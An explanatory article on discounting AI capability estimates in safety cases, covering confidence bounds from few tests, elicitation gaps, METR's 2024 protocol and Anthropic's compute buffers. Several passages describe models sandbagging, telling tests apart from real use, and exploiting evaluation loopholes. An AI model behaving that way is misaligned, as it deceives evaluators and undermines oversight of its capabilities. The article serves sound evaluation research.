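# Discounting capability estimates from sparse evaluations in AI safety cases

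## The problem: few tests, and tests that may read low

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in industries like nuclear power and aviation write them before major decisions, such as whether to license a plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) explains that these industries used to assure safety by following prescribed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that developers could follow the rules without thoroughly examining the safety of their own systems. Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives them convincing reasons to think otherwise.

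The idea has since spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases now figure in the safety policies of leading developers and in international research agendas. But they are awkward to apply to AI. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, so they know in advance what it should do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that AI developers discover a system's capabilities only after training it. A developer who wants to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore has to test it.

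Assessors usually have few tests to work from, and those tests may understate what the model can do. An assessor can allow for this by applying a fixed discount to the result, or by using Bayes' theorem to update a prior belief about the model. Comparing these methods requires knowing what the tests are evidence for and how their results can be wrong.

### From a failed task to a safety claim

The simplest safety case for an AI system is that it is too weak to do the damage. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, calls this an "inability argument" and compares it to arguing that a robber will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. If the robber is an adult in jail, the argument depends on the jail and is a control argument. Because an inability argument does not rely on safeguards, it has to hold with all of them removed, even if the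 developer published the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone could then run and modify.

To build an inability argument, a developer starts with a red team, a group that looks for ways to misuse or break the system. The red team lists strategies by which the system or its users could cause a given harm. These strategies are too dangerous to test directly, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a system must be able to do to carry out a strategy. For example, if the worry is that an AI system will break into a laboratory's servers and steal the weights of a more powerful system, a proxy task might be to identify authentication vulnerabilities from a list of relevant information. The team then tries hard to make the system succeed, including by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples of people doing the task. If the system still fails, the developer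 concludes that it is below the capability threshold, the level above which the inability argument fails or stronger safeguards are required.

Besides the failed task, that conclusion requires three things. The fine-tuning must reliably bring out whatever ability the system has, the system must stay incapable while people use, modify and retrain it, and the red team must be roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system itself. *Safety Cases* nonetheless rates the approach as potentially strong if the system is far from the threshold. For example, GPT-2, an early, weak language model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report rates the approach's scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published a template for an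 inability argument, which it describes as a proof of concept.

### Sampling error and bias

If a system fails every proxy task, there may have been too few tasks to reveal that it would succeed one time in ten. This sampling error shrinks as the number of independent tasks grows, at a rate statisticians can calculate.

Test results can also be biased low, and running more tests of the same kind will not correct this. The prompts may have been poor, or the system may have lacked tools that a determined user would give it. The tasks may have been unlike the real ones. The system may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

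*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of an evaluation that underestimated a model's capability. In the initial results of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model new scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around a model that let it act. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Testing ten times as many vulnerabilities with the original set-up would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but it would still have understated what the model could do.

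The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better prompting, tools or training would bring out. This example shows that the gap can be much larger than any sampling error a statistician would reasonably have reported. It does not show the gap's typical size, because it is a dramatic case on one class of vulnerability and part of the final jump comes from counting several attempts instead of one. Barnett and Thiergart add that other benchmarks have shown steadier gains with an unchanged model. The testing organisation METR has tried to measure such gaps on its own tasks.

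A fault of this kind also tends to affect all the tests at once. If evaluators run twenty tasks through one bad scaffold, it spoils all twenty results. The arithmetic that follows does not account for shared failures like this.

### No successes in twenty tasks

If a system attempts 20 independent tasks and succeeds at none, the evaluators have a null result, but the system's true success rate may still be above zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. The evaluators therefore still need to estimate how high the success rate could be.

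Bayes' theorem gives one way in. It starts from a prior, the belief held before the test, and yields a posterior, the belief held after it. For a plain yes-or-no question the theorem has a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the system is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the system is not. Suppose a dangerous system has a one in ten chance of succeeding at each task, and a harmless one never succeeds. The dangerous system would fail all 20 tasks with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and the harmless one would be certain to fail them all, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.12. An assessor who began at even odds would end with a probability of danger of about 11%, and one who began at 10% would end at about 1.3%. If the result were equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and both assessors' estimates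 would stay the same.

In practice nobody knows that a dangerous system succeeds at exactly one task in ten. It is more natural to treat the success rate as unknown and put a probability distribution over its possible values. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, set out the standard method, which uses the Beta distribution. A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, which behave like running counts of successes and failures. After s successes in n tasks,

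Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s).

A uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). After twenty failures and no successes, the posterior is Beta(1, 21), which has a mean of 1/22, or about 4.5%. The posterior probability that the true rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^21. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper credible bound of about 13.3%.

The other route needs no prior. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20, and the upper limit is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n straight failures and an error rate α, *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives this limit, the exact one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, as 1 − α^(1/n). With 20 tasks and α at 5%, it is 13.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p for small p, the bound is roughly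 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 15% for 20 tasks.

| Tasks, all failed | Credible bound, uniform prior | Exact confidence bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.3% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3% |

The credible and confidence bounds are numerically close but mean different things. An assessor who accepts the uniform prior can use the credible bound to say that there is a 95% probability that this system's success rate is below 13.3%. The confidence bound of 13.9% comes from a procedure which guarantees that, whatever the true rate, at least 95% of the calculated bounds would be at or above it if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times. It does not give a probability for this system's rate, though people often read it as if it did.

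The figures almost match because, for a run of failures, a uniform prior has exactly the same effect as one more failed task. Their closeness doesn't show that the choice of prior is harmless, since a different prior can change the bound a lot. Suppose an assessor had watched an earlier model fail 80 similar tasks and thought those results fully applicable to the new one. If she started from a uniform prior and counted all 100 failures, old and new, her bound would be 2.9%. Whether the older results do apply is a judgement about AI development that the formula doesn't cover.

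The bound also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 20 tasks are really five problems, each worded four slightly different ways, they may provide little more information than five tasks would, and the exact bound is then closer to 45% than to 14%. An evaluation can therefore look adequate but still be sparse, because it has few independent tasks, few runs of each task, or few tasks near the threshold.

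Even 100 tests without a failure are weak evidence for the levels of safety that people want. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a single test could stand in for a year of use, the rule of three would require about 30 million tests without a failure, which no developer will run. An inability argument avoids this problem by testing whether the model can do a step necessary for disaster instead of counting disasters, so it depends heavily on whether that step really is necessary.

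### What the bound does not cover

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with more training or better scaffolding, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it could be. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might also pick up the missing skill from material it reads during use.

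This is consistent with the upper bounds in the table above. The 13.9% is an upper bound on how often this system, prompted and equipped in this way, would succeed at tasks drawn from the same pool. Barnett and Thiergart accept predictions of that sort. They object to inferring from them what the system could do if other people used it or if it acted on its own.

The two authors conclude that a failure to elicit a capability is not, by itself, strong evidence that the capability is absent. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is not far below 1. That is surely right for a half-hearted evaluation, but it may be too strong for one in which skilled people spent months fine-tuning the model towards the task. A dangerous system would probably have shown some sign of the capability by then, so the null result should count for more. How much more depends on the kind of risk, and the two authors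 make a useful distinction here.

With misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could, not find the limit of what it can do. They may have advantages that outsiders lack unless someone steals the weights, such as access to a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune. When a misaligned system acts on its own, evaluators have no human attackers to compare themselves with, and the system may use abilities they never found. Fine-tuning can counter sandbagging where people can supply examples of success, but not for attacks that no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train on. *Safety Cases* treats fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available method but concedes that the assumptions behind it are poorly understood.

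In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart turn these worries into a demand on developers. Any safety claim that rests on evaluating an existing model, they argue, assumes at least the following:

- the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm;
- a system that fails the proxy task cannot succeed at the dangerous one;
- the evaluators have adequately brought out the model's capabilities.

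Claims about future models need further assumptions, including that warning signs appear early enough for someone to catch them. The paper argues that regulators should make developers publish their assumptions and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Without that, it argues, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

The disclosure part of this proposal takes little effort and is hard to object to, but the enforcement part is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart would stop the development of high-risk systems unless reviewers judge the assumptions to hold with very high probability. They also say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify the claim that autonomous capabilities have been fully elicited. Together, these positions would rule out any inability argument about a high-risk system acting on its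 own. Some readers will accept that result, but those who don't will need a way to use evidence whose assumptions are plausible but unproven.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, similarly describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Benchmarks often overstate practical usefulness because they leave out the complications of real tasks and because multiple-choice questions let models reach the right answer by shortcuts. Tests may also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Researchers have also observed sandbagging in experiments, although it is hard to know how far behaviour in the laboratory carries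 over to real use.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The study concerns reliability, not dangerous capability, but it shows that inferring how a model will behave in use from its test scores can fail, and capability estimates rely on the same inference.

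A developer cannot assume that overstatement and understatement cancel out, because the two errors have different consequences. A proxy test that exaggerates real-world ability may make the developer abandon a sound inability argument, whereas a dangerous system can pass as safe if a test understates its ability.

### Two kinds of discount

Assessors usually respond to these problems by discounting the evidence, which can mean two things. A safety margin is a fixed amount that the assessor adds to the measured capability before comparing it with the threshold. A confidence discount is a fixed reduction in how much confidence, or how strong a claim, the assessor lets the evidence support.

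Suppose that the threshold is a 20% success rate on the proxy tasks. The system with 20 failures has an exact upper bound of 13.9%, so it passes. An assessor who adds a margin of ten percentage points gets 23.9%, and it no longer does. An assessor who prefers a confidence discount leaves the 13.9% alone but refuses to accept 95% confidence in it, and allows the developer to claim, say, 80%. (The ten points and the 80% are invented for the example.)

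Discounting here means either raising the estimate of capability or lowering confidence in safety, and both weaken the safety claim. In ordinary English, to discount an estimate is to lower it, but lowering a capability estimate because the tests were sparse would be an error that makes the system look safer than the evidence supports.

Margins can be stated in different units. *Safety Cases* measures the margin in difficulty, as how much harder the dangerous act is than the hardest version of a task that the system can manage. The illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for further training with a stated share of the original computing power. A margin stated in training compute is a buffer. Once improvements or further training exceed these allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case.

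A margin in any unit protects against bias only if it is at least as large as the bias. Adding 20 percentage points to GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% gives 25%, still far below the 71% that better scaffolding produced. The confidence discount has a similar weakness, because an assessor can't tell from 20 failed tasks whether to cut confidence to 80% or to 50%. Bayesian updating has the same problem, because the assessor must estimate how likely a dangerous system would have been to fail all 20 tasks anyway, and must base that estimate on something other than the 20 results.

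## METR's 2024 protocol: a safety margin on task performance

In March 2024 METR published an example protocol for measuring whether an AI system could complete harmful projects on its own, whether or not a person had set it going. The protocol includes a safety margin for abilities that the tests miss. To set this margin, an assessor needs some idea of how far tests tend to understate what a system can do. Alongside the protocol, METR reported an experiment on how much a model improves when people keep working on it after its initial training.

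METR described the package as an early working draft, version 0.1, and has since moved to a different score. The protocol is still worth studying because it sets out each step between a failed task and a decision about safety.

### From task runs to a time horizon

Evaluators first fine-tune the model, rewrite the prompts and improve the tools to get the best performance they can on a set of development tasks. They then run the resulting system on separate held-out tasks, because a score on the tasks they tuned it on wouldn't show how it would do on other work.

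In its guidelines for this stage, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Evaluators repair these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, has no obvious fix. Evaluators try to reduce these on the development tasks but do not correct them during the final test. Some failures fall in between, because a fix that helps on one kind of task would hurt on another. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

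Spurious failures can make a score far too low. In a case reported in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark limited GPT-5.4 to five tokens (short chunks of text) per answer, but the service hosting the model rejected any limit below 16. All 2,189 questions returned an error message. The scoring program treated stray letters from A to D in the error text as answers and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. No sensible margin would cover an error of 81 percentage points, but anyone who read a few of the outputs would have noticed it. METR's protocol requires someone to read every run that fell short of full marks, so the margin only has to cover what those checks miss.

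To combine the results, METR groups tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled human. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level after that covers tasks about four times as long. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the seven averages to get a total, L. They then convert L into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's invented capability profiles looks like this:

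| Level | Time a human needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 94% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 80% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 10% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0% |

Here L is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34, so H is 4^3.34 minutes, or about 102.5 minutes (1.7 hours). At that length, the system's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. Adding 1 to L multiplies the horizon by four, and adding 0.5 doubles it.

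Very different systems can get similar scores. In another of METR's profiles, the system completes only 70% of the 4-to-15-minute tasks but also completes 20% of the month-long ones, which gives it a horizon of 2.8 hours. METR tells evaluators to assume such a score is misleading. Failures on easy tasks may come from poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses.

The score also uses average success, so a system that completes a task one time in ten gets a tenth of the credit. METR argues that most of its tasks are routine steps, and a system that usually fails them could not chain dozens together. METR says it would want to score a task differently if a single success among many attempts might be enough, as with building a biological weapon.

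### Repeating runs and comparing with a threshold

The same system can do well on a task in one run and badly in the next, so METR allows evaluators to repeat the tasks. Suppose a safety case depends on 95% confidence that the system is below some threshold. If the 95% interval includes the threshold after one run of every task, the evaluators can rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below it. Otherwise they must treat the system as above the threshold. Stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false pass more likely, so the evaluators need to correct the interval for early stopping.

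Repeating runs reduces the noise between them but doesn't add tasks, and METR had only one or two in the top two levels. METR also argued that moving from 95% to 99% confidence would matter little, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. A confidence discount applied to the interval would not address that uncertainty.

Evaluators adjust the score for what could happen after the test before comparing it with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. A developer about to publish a model's weights has to allow for other people fine-tuning the model, while a developer about to train a larger version has to allow for the extra scale. The threshold depends on how much risk is tolerable and how likely a system with a given score is to cause a catastrophe.

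METR did not feel able to defend a general mapping from scores to precautions, but it did offer one "very conservative" bound. For a model with a measured horizon below one hour, METR thought that keeping, using or deploying it, or scaling it up by as much as four times, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The system in the table has a horizon of 1.7 hours, so it would not qualify. The 0.1% is METR's judgement, and no calculation connects it to the one-hour score.

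Frontier models have since passed that level. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about one hour. The comparison with the 2024 bound is loose because METR had by then switched to the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). That method fits a curve to results on 170 tasks and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. METR later estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and still judged it a low-risk improvement on earlier models, on other grounds. METR never claimed that a system above one hour was dangerous, so this judgment is consistent with the 2024 bound. It expected developers who crossed an early threshold to pause and build better tests. But once every leading model is past the bound, it can't help decide which of them are safe.

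### The experiment behind the margin

To estimate how large the adjustment should be, METR built a series of agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested them on 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included programming puzzles, server repairs, difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point performance had stopped improving.

The weakest agent used the GPT-4 base model, the version before OpenAI's post-training, which taught it to follow instructions. It succeeded on 5 ± 2% of the tasks (95% interval). With the post-trained model, the same simple agent reached 30 ± 6%. METR then added better tools and a reward model, a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. At each step, the agent generated eight possible actions and took the one the reward model rated highest. Success rose to 38 ± 6%, but the eight-point gain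 was not statistically significant.

An assessor who had tested only the base model would have needed to add a margin of 33 points to reach the best result, compared with eight points for one who had tested the post-trained model. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has done competent post-training, though it also expected "substantial headroom" to remain.

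The eight-point gain is uncertain. If the two 6-point intervals were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about zero to about 16 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would probably narrow that interval. Even so, a cautious assessor would take the margin from the upper end of the range, because the true gain could be about twice the estimate even though the measured gain is not statistically significant.

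METR gave reasons why its figures might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty it expected to be informative for these agents, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at least once. Both choices could exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two prompting the base model, so the starting figure of 5% may be too low.

The figures might also be too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which supports a limited kind of training, and it did not try obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI's post-training may already have drawn out more of the model's ability on ordinary tasks than on dangerous ones.

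*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) overstates METR's result. It says METR showed that differences due to elicitation are much larger than differences between model versions, but METR found that OpenAI's post-training was worth about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

### Measurements from 2026

The most systematic later evidence concerns how long evaluators let a model work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, with far larger token budgets than usual and unlimited chances to resubmit an answer. They measured how much the models' performance improved beyond the budget that published evaluations typically allow.

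| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |

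An eight-point margin would have been more than enough on three of these benchmarks and, on average, too small on the other two. The software figures are small partly because published software tests already use large budgets. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. In half of the attempts, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was right, which an attacker may or may not be able to arrange. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

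The two cybersecurity tests in the study are closer to dangerous capabilities. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, a hundred times METR's 2024 budget. The AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the researchers work, also has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. METR saw a plateau at 500,000 tokens in agents built on GPT-4, and evaluators can't assume that newer models will plateau there too.

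More computing does not always improve performance. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports negligible gains from larger budgets for one model on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, though the model solved few of them at any budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rose with spending, but by very uneven amounts, and that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive security benchmark.

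Scaffolding can matter as much as computing budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that also made up a fifth of METR's 2024 experiment by weight. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the worst scaffold and 84% with the best. This 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only six points. On the harder questions, Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, depended most on its scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on theirs.

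The 28 points overstate the margin a careful evaluator would need, because they are the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, and under METR's guidelines evaluators should already use the best one they have. The worst scaffold also had different tools, and the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with the specialised products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and the products did no better with the two models tested. This is decent evidence that a skilled evaluator's remaining scaffold gap can be small on METR's kind of task. There is much less reason to expect a small gap when someone runs a benchmark once with its default settings.

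### From an average gap to a dangerous task

METR's experiment provides an average margin over a mixed set of mostly harmless tasks, but a safety case needs a margin for a particular system attempting a particular dangerous task. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight in that average, cybersecurity 2% and AI research 1%.

On FrontierMath, the spread across models was almost as large as the mean gain, so a margin set at the mean would have been too small for some of those models. There is also reason to expect larger gaps on dangerous tasks. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that a model is probably doing its best when someone asks for help debugging code, but may refuse or hold back on a long task that looks nefarious. This supports using a larger margin but doesn't establish how much larger it should be.

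The units are also a problem, because METR measured the gap in percentage points of success, while the protocol compares hours with a threshold. The number of hours a given gain adds depends on which levels it affects. The following table shows the effect of three gains on the profile with a horizon of 1.7 hours, with each success rate capped at 100%.

| Gain in success rate | Horizon if only levels 2–4 improve | Horizon if every level improves |
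|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 2.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 12 points | 2.8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 28 points | 4.9 hours | 11.6 hours |

The middle column is more realistic for small improvements, because a system that never completes a 16-hour task is unlikely to start doing so with slightly better prompts. But the choice of column can matter as much as the size of the gain, and the experiment gives no basis for choosing.

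Percentage points are also a poor guide near zero. Below 30 million tokens, every model's completion rate on The Last Ones was 0%, so adding eight points would have given 8%, whatever the model could do with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues give partial credit by scoring the same exercise on 32 milestones, which lets evaluators see a model getting closer before it finishes. Near 100%, there may be no room to add eight points. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrower cyber suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

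A margin stated in terms of score is still useful because a developer can commit to it before the test, outsiders can check the arithmetic, and later results can show whether it was large enough. METR's guidelines suggest having a second team try to beat the first team's result, and comparing projected performance with what systems later achieve. The one informal check of this kind comes from Barnes, who said that METR had forecast how quickly the public would get more out of GPT-4 than METR's evaluators had, and that the surprises were at the low end of what it expected. Like Barnett and Thiergart, though, she saw no good evidence of upper bounds.

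A generous score margin is a reasonable allowance for ordinary shortfalls in prompting and tools when the model is far below the threshold and the tasks are closely related to the danger in question. The case for it is weak when the model is close to the threshold or the tasks are only distantly related to the danger. Barnes thought the main obstacle was the lack of a good scale, where a point means the same near the bottom as near the top. Some developers have instead stated their buffers in training compute, which at least has a well-defined unit.

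## Anthropic's training-compute buffer, and acting when tests cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic (2023) set its safety margin in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. METR later set its own in points of test score. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. It counted as ASL-3 even if it needed further training or better tools to meet either condition, provided these cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready.

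### A 6x buffer and a 4x testing interval

Raw compute is a poor guide to capability because training methods improve. Anthropic therefore used effective compute, which is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train the same model without any improvements in technique. If a developer doubles its compute and also makes its methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises 4x. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, which for a language model reflects how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data.

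Anthropic committed to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, aiming for a 6x gap in effective compute between the two points.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so a sixfold buffer puts the warning level at 100. A model at 99 units passes its test. The next test comes at 396 units, four times as much compute. The model triggers the warning and Anthropic pauses, with the model still about a third short of the dangerous level. This works only if the buffer is larger than the testing interval. Here it is larger by a factor of 1.5, which leaves room for training that continues while evaluators work and for anything the tests miss.

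Anthropic then had to turn the 6x buffer into a test threshold. For autonomy, it listed five placeholder tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought a 10% success rate would be easy to improve. Under METR's protocol, one success in ten tries would earn a tenth of the credit for the task. Passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic called this 50% threshold conservative and said it implemented the buffer, but published no calculation connecting 50% to 6x.

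The test could also miss. With five tasks, a model has to pass three to trigger the warning. If it has the same chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the figures are:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of triggering the warning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 99% |

Anthropic set the pass mark with a success rate of one in ten in mind, but a model that succeeds at that rate would fail to trigger the warning almost a quarter of the time. Anthropic expected to replace these tasks with better ones, and using more tasks would make such misses less common.

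### What a compute buffer assumes

A compute buffer only works if the dangerous capability rises smoothly and predictably with compute. Suppose the warning level is a 50% success rate on some set of tasks and the dangerous level is 80% (an invented figure). If success follows a standard S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, a model might need 6x the compute to go from 50% to 80%. If the curve is twice as steep, it would need only √6, or about 2.4x. That is less than the 4x testing interval, so a model could pass one test and be over the dangerous level by the next.

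A developer can estimate the slope for ordinary skills by testing a series of models, but this is much harder for a skill that no model has yet shown. Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance might not scale linearly with compute in the middle of training. Its *Risk Report* (2026) still lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

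The buffer also has to cover improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, so their effect has to be converted into compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, counts these improvements in months because Anthropic had no more precise metric for their effect. It includes an informal estimate that they multiplied effective compute by about 3 each year between 2018 and 2024.

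That estimate allows a rough check of the original buffer. In the worst case, a model scales up by almost 4x between tests while almost three months of other improvements accumulate. Three months at 3x a year is a factor of about 1.3, so the total is about 5.3x, just inside the buffer. With six months between tests, the factor is about 1.7 and the total is about 6.9x, which exceeds the buffer.

An average rate may also be misleading about a particular danger. To check whether a 6x buffer would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's jump with Project Naptime's scaffolding, an assessor would need to know how much extra training would have produced the same gain, which the test scores don't show.

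### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Only the first version of the policy had a numerical buffer.

| Version | In force from | When Anthropic must reassess its models | Numerical buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 6x |
| 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 | October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025 | After a 4x increase, or six months of post-training improvements | None |
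| 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | No compute interval; a Risk Report every three to six months | None |

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Anthropic also concluded that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to predict confidently exactly what buffer it needed, although it hoped to have one eventually.

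The second group of versions replaced the buffer with an argument much like a safety case. Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to harm, run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it. It also had to forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of tests, though these forecasts were informal. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit the next increase in training to less than 4x, in effect setting a buffer case by case.

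In version 2.0, Anthropic also decided that the autonomous abilities it had originally treated as a trigger for ASL-3 did not need ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. Even an exact 6x buffer below the original threshold would have been measured from the wrong point.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic gives its evidence and explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and acknowledges that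 developers may therefore disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

Dropping the 6x figure was reasonable, because Anthropic had never shown that its tests produced a 6x gap. But outsiders could at least have asked Anthropic to demonstrate the gap, and "significantly more capable" gives them much less to check. The change may matter beyond Anthropic, because frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

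### How infrequent testing delays detection

Growth in effective compute can use up the buffer between tests even when every test is accurate. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew about 35x a year from 2018 to 2024, through larger training runs, better algorithms and post-training improvements. At that rate, it grows 2.4x in three months and 5.9x in six, so six months without a test could use up almost all of the original buffer. The 4x trigger in versions 2.0 to 2.2 guarded against part of this growth. The later versions depend more on Anthropic noticing that a model has become significantly more capable, though Anthropic may well test more often than it has to report.

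Missed detections make the delay longer. If a model can become dangerous at any point between tests, the average wait for the next test is half the interval. Each miss then adds a whole interval. For an interval T and a probability q that each test catches the capability, the average delay is:

T/2 + T × (1 − q)/q

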